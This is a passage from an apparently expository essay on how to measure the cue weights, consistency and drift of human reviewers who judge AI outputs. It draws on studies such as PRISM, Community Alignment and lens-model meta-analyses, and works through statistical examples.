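*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backward from people's choices between pairs of answers to a short list of principles that would reproduce them. This reverses constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges outputs by a written list of principles. For each pair, a language model proposes principles that could explain the person's choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair. The software discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply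 to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest. Finally, a language model tries to reproduce the original choices using only the finished list.

The researchers tested the method on choices they had generated from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles it recovered often closely matched those rules. They then generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 human choices, picked out the ones that suggested a bias, and checked these on about 13,000 choices from three datasets, including PRISM. When one answer used numbered lists more than the other, people chose it 62–73% of the time. They chose the "overly lengthy" answer 52–58% of the time, a weak tendency at best.

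Findeis and colleagues also wrote personal lists of principles for two users, one based on 9 choices and the other on 12. Each list predicted its own user's choices better than the other user's. But there were too few choices to hold any back for testing, and with so few, software can pick a principle that fits only by chance, as a new reviewer can with six starting cases. A principle that favors one answer or the other at random will match at least 7 of 9 choices about 9% of the time, so four or five out of 50 such principles would look convincing.

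In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify how answers differ before they look at which ones people chose. They convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the chance that people choose an answer, adjusting for length.

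The early steps are useful even before anyone has reviewed anything, because an analyst can't infer a reviewer's preference about something that never varies. If every answer in a test cites a source, the analyst won't learn how the reviewer treats answers without one. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models and differed in tone, style and willingness to answer. In another dataset, Community Alignment, one model wrote all four answers with instructions to express diverse values, and they differed mostly in topic and content. People received the same instructions for these conversations in both datasets, but the two datasets could measure quite different preferences.

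The method found some rules that few analysts would have listed. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often harmful. Reddit users rewarded slang and jokes, while the reviewers in PRISM and in Anthropic's early data marked them down. The researchers also compared the features with reviewers' written explanations in Community Alignment. At least one of the four features that applied to a pair matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four features that didn't apply.

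A plausible description of a reviewer's rule can still be wrong. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The reviewers were probably penalizing answers for going off topic, because when Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Dislike of environmentalism could also explain the drop, but it is less likely because three quarters of the reviewers placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

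Both groups warn that the features they find may only correlate with what people are responding to, and Findeis and colleagues add that several lists may fit the same choices equally well. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and the choice alone can't rule out that the student chose by alphabetical order.

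Their solution is to ask the person. After each choice, participants saw a few statements about what they seemed to prefer, and could confirm, delete or change them. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies, these corrections helped predict other choices by the same people. Reviewers may know less about why an answer on tax law seems reliable to them than about which movies they like. But showing a reviewer the inferred rule takes little effort, and an objection may point to a cue that the analyst missed.

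### Varying the cues and collecting enough verdicts

After listing the cues a reviewer might be using, the analyst needs outputs in which those cues don't all appear together. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of answers with a numbered list and 70% of those without one, and doesn't care about length. In ordinary work, 80 of 100 long answers have a numbered list, but only 20 of 100 short ones do. The reviewer will accept 86% of the long answers and 74% of the short ones, and so will seem to prefer long answers. If the analyst assembles 50 answers of each combination (long with a list, long without, short with, short without), the reviewer will accept 80% of both long and short answers.

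A statistical model can also separate the two cues in ordinary work, by comparing long and short answers that both have lists, but this takes more verdicts. If the correlation between the cues is r, the analyst needs about 1/(1 − r²) times as many verdicts to estimate either weight as precisely as with uncorrelated cues. That is 1.6 times as many at the correlation of 0.6 in this example, and 5.3 times as many at 0.9.

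The analyst can pick a balanced set from a large pool of ordinary outputs or have a language model rewrite some of them. Rewriting can produce oddities, such as a one-sentence answer under three headings, and a reviewer who notices them may start to judge differently. The set should also contain outputs that people can have an opinion about, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that analysts often learn nothing about people's values from ratings of greetings and routine exchanges. They recommend letting reviewers answer "cannot judge" without penalty, since a forced verdict may not reflect any preference.

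For accept-or-reject verdicts, the usual model is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is the value of a cue, such as 1 if the answer has a source and 0 if it doesn't. Each b is the reviewer's weight for that cue, and a reflects how lenient the reviewer is in general. A computer fits a and the b values to the verdicts, much as developers fit a reward model. A reward model is in effect a huge version of policy capturing, fitted to all the reviewers together and with cues that nobody can read.

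A week of a reviewer's work is enough to reveal a strong rule but not a mild preference. Suppose half of the outputs have a cue and the reviewer accepts about 80% of all outputs. After 40 verdicts, the estimated difference in acceptance rate between outputs with and without the cue has a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The margin falls to about 11 points after 200 verdicts and is still about 6 after 800. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined studies in which each person made 88 judgments on average.

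PRISM participants rated only about 21 answers each, which was too few to establish anyone's weights, though people did differ from one another in lasting ways. The average weight for length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spread their ratings. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal, but the data were not enough to identify them. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02.

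Simulations confirmed that this was mostly due to a shortage of data. Even if people really differed by the estimated amount, the length weights estimated from two halves of each person's conversations would have had a correlation of only 0.04. A very rough extrapolation suggests that reaching even 0.5 would take about 120 conversations, or some 450 ratings, per person. A test that deliberately varied length should need fewer.

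A model fitted to only a few verdicts can match them by accident, so the analyst should hold back some of the reviewer's verdicts and check whether the model predicts them. It has to predict them more accurately than two simpler methods. One is to guess that the reviewer accepts everything, which is right 80% of the time for someone who accepts 80% of outputs. The other is to use a model fitted to all the reviewers together. If the reviewer's own model is no more accurate than the group model, the analyst has no good evidence that the reviewer is using an idiosyncratic rule.

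In PRISM, the group's model ranked 65.8% of held-back pairs correctly. Adding personal weights didn't help, and the best of the other kinds of personal information added only 0.13 percentage points. Movva and colleagues did better by estimating a single personal weight, for paragraphs over bulleted lists, and only for reviewers who had given many verdicts. They started from the group's weight and adjusted it using up to 16 of the reviewer's conversations, which improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, the gain was larger if they chose those whose answers differed most in formatting. As a group, the reviewers strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

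### Comparing a reviewer's weights with the right ones

Cue weights describe how a reviewer judges, but not how well. To measure that, the analyst takes outputs whose correct verdicts are known, fits a second model that predicts those verdicts from the same cues, and compares the two models. The framework for this comparison is the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. People often can't observe what they have to judge, so they rely on cues, as if looking through a lens.

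Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) use a study by Hillel Einhorn as an illustration in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. Three pathologists examined 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and judged how severe each case was. Einhorn could compare the nine features on the slides with both the pathologists' judgments and how long the patients had lived. The correlation between the judgments and survival was almost zero.

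The lens model equation breaks such a result into parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r_a (achievement) | The correlation between the reviewer's verdicts and the correct ones. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship. |
| G (matching) | The correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high if the reviewer weights the cues in about the right proportions. |
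| R_e (predictability) | How well the cues predict the correct verdict when given the best possible weights. |
| R_s (consistency) | How well the cues predict the reviewer's verdicts when given the weights that fit this reviewer best. |
| C (unmodeled knowledge) | The correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the reviewer uses a valid cue that the analyst left out, or combines the listed cues in a valid way that the models don't allow for. |

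The equation assumes ordinary linear regression, so it suits scores on a scale better than accept-or-reject verdicts.

Suppose C is 0, the cues predict quality moderately well (R_e = 0.6), and the reviewer is fairly consistent (R_s = 0.8) but weights the cues poorly (G = 0.5). Achievement is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. Learning better weights, so that G rises to 0.9, would increase it to 0.43, while applying the old weights with perfect consistency would increase it only to 0.30. This reviewer mainly needs to weight the cues differently, and telling them to be more careful won't help much.

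The advice is the opposite for a reviewer who already has good weights. If G is 0.9, perfect consistency would raise achievement from 0.43 to 0.54, while perfect weights would raise it only to 0.48. Either way, the reviewer can't exceed 0.6 without checking the facts or finding better cues.

The last part of the equation can matter too. If the first reviewer also notices a valid sign that the analyst didn't list, and C is therefore 0.3, achievement rises from 0.24 to 0.38, so an analyst who ignored C would underestimate this reviewer.

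Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 judgment tasks. On average, people's cue weights matched the correct ones well (G = 0.81), the cues were informative (R_e = 0.79), people were consistent (R_s = 0.80), and achievement was 0.55. Matching was worse on tasks with more than three cues, at 0.71 versus 0.88 on the rest. AI outputs have dozens of cues, so reviewers may well do worse than the average suggests. Participants in many of those studies could also learn over several rounds, which reviewers can seldom do.

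Kaufmann and colleagues included only studies without feedback, which are more like review work. Achievement was about zero for psychologists and case managers predicting which prison inmates would be violent, but 0.98 for psychology students forecasting sales. People's success at one kind of judgment is therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers will do at another.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, a formula fitted to someone's judgments typically predicted the truth better than the person did, with an average correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.55. The formula uses the person's own weights but applies them the same way every time. In the worked example, the formula would score 0.30 and the reviewer 0.24. An organizer could use such a formula as a second opinion, though it leaves out anything the reviewer knows beyond the listed cues.

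When achievement is low, the analyst should check whether the outputs contained any useful signs. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for judgments by language models. In a pilot test, models judged whether people or an AI had written German chat messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI messages, identified at most 7% and 14% of their own. Simple programs that looked only at words and short phrases could separate human and AI texts well, so the texts did contain useful signs that the models failed to use.

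### Rules that don't add up

Policy capturing usually models a reviewer's judgment as a sum of cues, but many real rules aren't additive. For example, a reviewer may first check whether the answer has a source, reject it if it doesn't, and consider other cues only if it does.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarizes older research in which weighted sums fitted human judgments quite well and more complicated patterns usually explained little extra. But a good fit doesn't prove that people were computing a weighted sum. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* points out that researchers who used these models mostly wanted to explain how accurate people's judgments were, and paid less attention to how people reached them.

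Suppose a reviewer rejects an answer only if it is both long and unsourced. The analyst gives this reviewer 50 answers of each combination and fits a weighted sum:

| Answer | Actual rejection rate | Rejection rate predicted by a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Long, no source | 100% | 75% |
| Long, with a source | 0% | 25% |
| Short, no source | 0% | 25% |
| Short, with a source | 0% | −25% |

If the analyst predicts a rejection whenever the figure is above 50%, the model gets every verdict right, including any held back for testing. But it describes a reviewer who dislikes both long answers and unsourced ones, when this reviewer accepts answers with only one of these faults. The model's R_s is also only 0.82, so an organizer who took it at face value would ask a perfectly consistent reviewer to be more consistent.

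The rule is obvious from the rejection rates in the table, so an analyst should always look at the main combinations of cues as well as the weights. Adding a term for "long and unsourced" would also let the model capture the rule. Showing a reviewer the same outputs again without warning helps to distinguish an inconsistent reviewer from one with a complicated rule, as the next section explains.

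### Changing one cue at a time

Even a model that passes all these tests may be based on the wrong cue. To find out whether a cue affects the verdict, the analyst has to change only that cue. Park and colleagues did this for a group of people by varying only how confident the AI's reasoning sounded. An analyst can do the same for one reviewer with pairs of outputs that differ only in the cue being tested.

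For example, the analyst takes 40 answers that contain a numbered list and rewrites each as ordinary paragraphs with the same content. The reviewer gets the two versions several weeks apart, mixed into their normal work, and sees the list first in half of the pairs. Most pairs will probably get the same verdict twice. Suppose 10 pairs get different verdicts, and in 9 of those the reviewer accepts the list and rejects the paragraphs. If the format made no difference, a result at least that favorable to lists would happen only about 1% of the time.

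Pairs also work for reviewers who compare two answers side by side, but then the difference is easy to see and the reviewer may guess the purpose of the test. Mixing a few such pairs with many ordinary ones makes this less likely. A reviewer with no preference would choose the list in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time.

Some cues are hard to change on their own. Lengthening an answer adds words that may be useful detail or padding, so the analyst can make one longer version of each kind. A reviewer who prefers the detailed version to the original, but not the padded one, was not using length itself, whatever weight the model gave it. Sources need similar care, because adding a real source also gives the reviewer something to check. Adding a source that is irrelevant to the claim tests whether its presence is enough to sway the reviewer.

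Pairs that share every visible cue and differ only in correctness are also useful. One version might change a single drug dosage, for instance. If a reviewer accepts both versions equally often, their verdicts don't depend on whether the dosage is right.

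## Detecting changes in a reviewer's standards

Cue weights describe the rule a reviewer was using when they gave the verdicts, and a month later the reviewer may be using a different one. The share of outputs a reviewer accepts is the easiest thing to track, but it can change when the reviewer's standard hasn't. A reviewer might accept 90% of sound answers and 40% of faulty ones. If one answer in five is faulty, they accept 80% overall. If a model update halves the share of faulty answers, they accept 85% with the same standard. To detect a change in the reviewer, an organizer has to hold the outputs constant or know which are faulty.

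### Why standards move

Some change is unavoidable, because people work out what they want partly by looking at outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for an AI tool that extracted names from tweets. The participants marked sample outputs as good or bad, and software used their marks to choose among possible checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were only by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

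Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of errors, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first required everything the tool extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, both wanted to require this of only most items. One of the two also twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks, and a consistency check would have counted those verdicts in the participant's favor.

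Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in longer sessions, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. Their study is small and its models are old, but in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in nutrition and math teaching. Experts and ordinary users wrote criteria after reading only the request, and again after reading a model's output. Their criteria changed, drawing the second time on features that the output happened to contain. Criteria formed this way may suit that output better than the next one.

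Standards can also change for reasons unrelated to the outputs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. An organizer who tests reviewers on a Monday morning in March and a Friday afternoon in April could easily mistake tiredness for a new standard.

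### Telling learning from drift

A reviewer's new standard may be better than the old one. If it brings their verdicts closer to the correct ones, the organizer should keep the change. The organizer can check this by having the reviewer apply the new standard to old outputs with established answers, then comparing the reviewer's old and new verdicts with those answers.

Suppose a reviewer judges 60 old answers again, half of them faulty, and changes the verdict on 14. The number of changes says little until the organizer looks at their direction:

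| The 14 changed verdicts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 11 correct an earlier mistake and 3 introduce a new one | The reviewer has learned |
| All 14 go from "reject" to "accept", for 7 sound answers and 7 faulty ones | The reviewer has become more lenient but no better at telling sound answers from faulty ones |
| 7 go from "reject" to "accept" and 7 the other way, with as many new mistakes as corrections | The reviewer is inconsistent, with no sign of a new standard |

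If the changes were random, 11 or more corrections out of 14 would happen only about 3% of the time. The reviewer's accuracy stays the same in the second and third rows, so an organizer who tracked only accuracy would miss the new leniency in the second. That leniency could matter a great deal if releasing a faulty answer does more harm than rejecting a sound one.

The test set should include some recent outputs as well as the old answers. A reviewer may have learned to spot the latest model's typical errors, and that knowledge could be useless or even misleading on its predecessor's answers. The reviewer can judge the recent outputs by the new standard, though there are no old verdicts to compare them with.

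Many judgments have no established answer, so whether a change in standard counts as drift depends on who has the authority to make it. The practitioners who settled for mostly proper nouns were deciding what they wanted from their own tool, but a hired reviewer who made the same decision without telling anyone would have drifted. In both cases, the earlier verdicts no longer mean the same as the later ones. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a grading scheme halfway through a pile of assignments and have to go back to those already graded.

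Reviewers seem to improve with practice, at least on some tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On the second pass they were faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and more certain of their answers. The psychologists and communication experts among them also listed more intentions and consequences. The total number of technique labels hardly changed (1,821 and 1,816), but on average people repeated only 65% of the original labels for a technique.

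The researchers had no established answers, so they couldn't check directly whether the later labels were better. Instead, they used each set of labels to teach AI models the task. Given 30 examples, one model scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, where 1 would be a perfect match with the group's labels on the other dialogues. The improvement was small but appeared in every comparison that used majority labels.

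Learning may not fully explain why the later labels matched better. Participants had a question-and-answer session after the first pass, before they labeled the other dialogues. If they had merely switched to a different standard at that point and kept to it, the later labels would also have matched better. Agreement rose slightly among the experts (from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but not among the others. This fits the idea that people with some background learn more from practice, but agreement can also rise because people converge on the same mistake.

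### What each method can catch

Organizers have four main ways to look for a change:

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items: the same output, shown again unannounced | Inconsistency, and a general move toward leniency or strictness | A wrong rule that the reviewer applies the same way every time |
| Reworded pairs: two versions with the same meaning | Verdicts that depend on wording | A wrong rule that has nothing to do with wording |
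| Known-answer items: outputs with an established verdict, mixed into ordinary work | Errors, including consistent ones, and whether they have become more common | Kinds of error that the chosen items don't include |
| Rater-drift models: statistical estimates of each reviewer's strictness over time | A reviewer who has become stricter or more lenient than colleagues | A wrong but stable rule, and any shift that all reviewers share unless some items are repeated |

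A reviewer who consistently applies a wrong rule passes every consistency check. In the invented example, one reviewer rejects any answer that begins by restating the question. If an organizer shows this reviewer the same 50 answers every month, all 50 verdicts will stay the same, even if someone rewords the answers but keeps the restated question. The reviewer's strictness will also stay the same. Yet the rule makes this reviewer less accurate than accepting every answer would.

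Only items with known answers would reveal a change in a reviewer's standards, and the organizer has to choose them as carefully as a new reviewer's first cases. If every faulty item lacks a source and every sound item has one, a reviewer who rejects unsourced answers and accepts the rest will get a perfect score.

Repeated items are still useful because they need no answer key, so they work even for questions of taste. A reviewer who contradicts their own earlier judgments half the time can't be applying any rule reliably.

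### One research idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in or near their own field. Each researcher rated seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system and one from a published paper, all rewritten in the same format. The AI-generated ideas could change between rounds, but the published one was repeated unchanged, and no participant knew in advance that an idea would reappear. Participants rated overall quality from 0 to 10 and also scored eight qualities such as originality and clarity.

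The overall rating of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice and 0 that the first rating did not help predict the second. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical random error in a single rating, was 1.585 points.

That error determines how far one person has to move before the change is credible. Both ratings contain it, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.585, or about 2.24 points. If a person's opinion hasn't changed, 95% of the differences will be smaller than

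1.96 × 2.24 ≈ 4.4 points.

A researcher who gave an idea a 4 in the first round and an 8 in the second may not have changed their opinion of it. On a 10-point scale, very few individual score changes are large enough to show a change of opinion.

Averages over many people are more precise than individual ratings. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). When the researchers removed extreme ratings in several ways, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 and was statistically significant under only some of these methods. The study is good evidence that individual ratings are noisy but, despite the paper's title, weak evidence that the group's standard drifted. It also found no clear change in how much each of the eight qualities counted toward the overall rating, though it could have missed a modest change.

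The researchers also concluded that an improvement in the AI ideas disappeared after they corrected for changes in how each person rated, but their data don't really support this. Between the rounds, they adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round's ratings and used it to choose the second round's AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16. The confidence interval for this corrected estimate runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it still includes a real gain of 0.29. Subtracting a single noisy rating made the estimate much less precise.

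Repeating more items would have made smaller changes detectable. If the errors are independent, the smallest credible change in a person's average rating shrinks with the square root of the number of repeated items, from 4.4 points with one item to about 2 points with five and 1 point with twenty. Zhang and colleagues repeated only one item because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. An organizer whose reviewers work every day can spread twenty repeats over a week or two. The error may also be smaller for ordinary work, since the promise of an early research idea is unusually hard to judge.

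### Three ratings of the same greeting

Some datasets contain repeated items by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, for people who had rated the same answer more than once. One participant typed "Hello" three times, received the same friendly offer of help each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another correct answer, about whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find), got 89 and 15 from the same person.

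The search found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, all greetings, thanks or plain facts, the researchers judged that the person probably had no real preference. In 14 others, they saw two reasonable ways to judge the answer. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one participant rated it both 87 and 54. In another four, people had probably not read carefully. One of them gave 47 and later 1 to a reply that only repeated their own words.

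These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, and the other answers shown could also have affected the scores. PRISM participants often rated several models' answers to the same message, so a plain greeting could have scored lower beside a charming one than beside a bad one. An organizer who repeats an item should therefore show it with the same alternatives as before.

The overall rates of inconsistency are harder to interpret than these examples. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) got ratings at least 15 points apart from the same person. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a request, the figure was 240 of 673 (36%). But the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. In the other 71, the person may have given different ratings because the answers differed. A wider search of PRISM found tens of thousands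 of similar pairs and a rate of about 55%, which may well include different answers too. In PluriHarms, the researchers thought that four of the seven pairs of requests differed in how harmful they were.

The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two requests in each pair equivalent apart from wording. Even so, about 17% of the time, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Differences of more than 30 points were more common for the reactor pair (24%) and a pair about finding flaws in software (22%) than for a pair about where bank executives had studied (5%). Reviewers may depend more on alarming words when they don't understand the subject, but three pairs are too few to establish that, and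 a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

### What filtering out inconsistent reviewers does

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent reviewers, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. People with a high ratio counted as inconsistent. The measure used no repeated items or reworded pairs.

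A high ratio doesn't prove that someone contradicted themselves. A person who gives 20 to a mild request about privacy and 90 to a serious one may be drawing a sensible distinction, yet looks less consistent than someone who gives both 95. People with low ratios also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only them makes the panel stricter and will reverse some close verdicts, whether or not they are better judges.

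The researchers also simulated panels of five people. The verdicts differed from the full group's on 17 requests when the panels came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how these counts produce the 18.6% figure, which may therefore show only how much verdicts on harm depend on who is on the panel.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging many people's judgments would not cancel out their errors, because the inconsistent people were also more lenient and would push the average in one direction. That argument depends on the same doubtful ratio. They argue more convincingly that better statistical models of noise would not solve the problem. A person with no opinion and a person swayed by wording may produce equally scattered ratings, but the organizer should discard the first person's verdict and rewrite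 the question for the second.

The researchers argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. They concede that they don't know how common the problem is in training data generally, or whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so an organizer can't avoid the problem by hiring for those traits.

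Checking whether a reviewer's standards have changed is fairly cheap. One recommendation is to repeat 5–8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the accompanying example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch most reviewers who are answering at random, if the organizer allows for chance matches. Someone who accepts 80% of answers at random will give the same verdict twice 68% of the time, and match on 17 or more of 20 repeats about 8% of the time. But twenty accept-or-reject verdicts are far too few to reveal a modest change in standards.

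### How many known-answer items it takes

Attention checks are a simple kind of known-answer item, and reviewers can pass them while their accuracy falls. Mou and colleagues examined a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers had each labeled 200 small pictures of things like cats and trucks. The correct labels were known, and workers were right about 95% of the time. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 pictures and the last 100 for 18 of them. Half of those 18 had passed the attention checks. One worker, who passed nine checks out of ten, fell to about 15% accuracy for roughly 20 pictures and then recovered.

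Fewer than 1% of workers had a drop that size, but the task was easy and they did only 200 pictures. People who judge legal advice for months may change more. To find out, the organizer has to compare their error rates in two periods on items with known answers, which takes more items than most people would guess.

Suppose a reviewer now wrongly accepts 10% of faulty answers, and the organizer wants to know if this rises to 30%. The usual formula for the number of items needed in each period is

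n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the result is (1.11 + 0.46)²/0.04, or about 62 items per period. Smaller changes take many more:

| Wrongly accepted items rise from 10% to | Known-answer items needed per period |
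|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 30% | 62 |
| 20% | 199 |
| 15% | 686 |

All of these items have to be faulty, because a reviewer can't wrongly accept a sound one. If the organizer took them at random from ordinary work in which one answer in five is faulty, it would take about 310 answers with established verdicts to get 62 faulty ones. Choosing faulty answers deliberately takes less work, but adding all 62 to one week's 200 ordinary answers would raise the share of faulty answers from 20% to 39%. A reviewer might notice the increase and become stricter, so the test itself could change the standards it was meant to monitor.

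A more practical plan is to add ten faulty and ten sound known-answer items each week. This adds 10% to the reviewer's workload and raises the share of faulty answers only to about 23%. The organizer can also use the sound items to check whether the reviewer has begun to reject too much. After six weeks the organizer has 60 of each kind, almost enough for one period, so comparing two periods takes about three months. By then, a reviewer whose standard slipped halfway through will have judged more than a thousand ordinary answers by the new standard.

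Using the same items in both periods can reduce the number needed to roughly 40 in the best case, because the two sets no longer differ in difficulty. But reviewers may remember an unusual answer, especially if they discussed it with a colleague, and this would make their standards look steadier than they are.

An organizer with ten reviewers also has to expect false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, there is a 40% chance that at least one reviewer will appear to have changed when nobody has. A single alarm is a reason to collect more items for that reviewer before drawing conclusions. If the organizer only wants to know whether the group as a whole has become more lenient, the reviewers can split the 62 items, about six each.

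Known-answer items also depend on their answers being right. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single expert's verdict would make a poor answer key for that kind of work. Organizers can get more reliable answers by using items with errors that anyone could confirm, such as a wrong dosage or a quotation that isn't in the source, but these items test only whether the reviewer still catches errors of that sort.

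### Methods from exam marking

Exam boards have the same problem when many examiners mark different essays over several weeks. Some examiners are stricter than others, and some become stricter or more lenient as they go. A common tool for separating the examiner's strictness from the quality of the essays is the many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For accept-or-reject verdicts, a simple version is

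P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q − s)).

Here q is how acceptable the output is, and s is how strict the reviewer is in a given period. A computer estimates both from a large table of verdicts. If a reviewer's s falls by 1, an 80% chance of accepting an output rises to 92%, and a 50% chance rises to 73%.

This method can use ordinary verdicts, so it needs far fewer special items. With 200 verdicts in each of two periods and an acceptance rate of about 80%, the margin of error for the change in s is roughly 0.5, before allowing for uncertainty about the outputs. That is precise enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 80% to around 87% on comparable outputs.

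Comparing reviewers' strictness works only if their assignments overlap. If every output goes to just one reviewer, the analyst can't tell whether a reviewer who rejects many outputs is strict or got worse ones. Having two or three people judge some of the same outputs solves this problem within a given period.

To compare two periods, reviewers must judge some of the same outputs in both. The equation depends only on the difference between q and s, so it predicts the same verdicts whether every reviewer becomes more lenient by 1 or every output improves by 1. Without repeated outputs, an analyst might conclude that a new model was better when all the reviewers had become more lenient. Comparing reviewers with one another wouldn't reveal the change, since they would agree as much as before.

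A shared shift of this kind is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in review work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under prolonged stress, for instance because they also label disturbing material, may come to prefer different answers. Colleagues with the same working conditions could then change together, and averaging their verdicts wouldn't remove the effect. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and have no results yet. They also point out that public datasets seldom record workload, breaks or what reviewers read beforehand. An organizer can easily record all of these, and a shared shift will be difficult to explain without them.

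Estimates of strictness can also miss a complete change of rule. Suppose a reviewer stops rejecting answers without sources and starts rejecting long ones, which are equally common. The reviewer still rejects the same share of outputs, so the estimated strictness may hardly change. Many verdicts on repeated items would reverse, in both directions, but an inconsistent reviewer could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the analyst can estimate the reviewer's cue weights separately for each period. An inconsistent reviewer will have weak weights in both periods, while a reviewer who changed rules will have a strong weight for sources in the first and for length in the second.

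## What combining reviewers' judgments removes and what training keeps

Organizers often ask several people to judge the same output and then take the average score or majority verdict. This removes much of the error that comes from individual reviewers' own rules but leaves shared rules in place, and training can then strengthen them.

### What averaging removes

Suppose five reviewers score answers from 0 to 100, and one of them follows a rule of adding 11 points to long answers. This raises a long answer's average score by 2.2 points. If only one of twenty reviewers followed the rule, the average would rise by about half a point. If all the reviewers follow it, the average rises by 11 points, however many reviewers there are.

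Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of one reviewer's error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same. When n reviewers' errors are added up, the variance of the total contains n terms of σ², one for each reviewer, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each reviewer paired with each other reviewer. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

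[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The square root of this is the typical error of the average. With σ = 10, it works out as follows:

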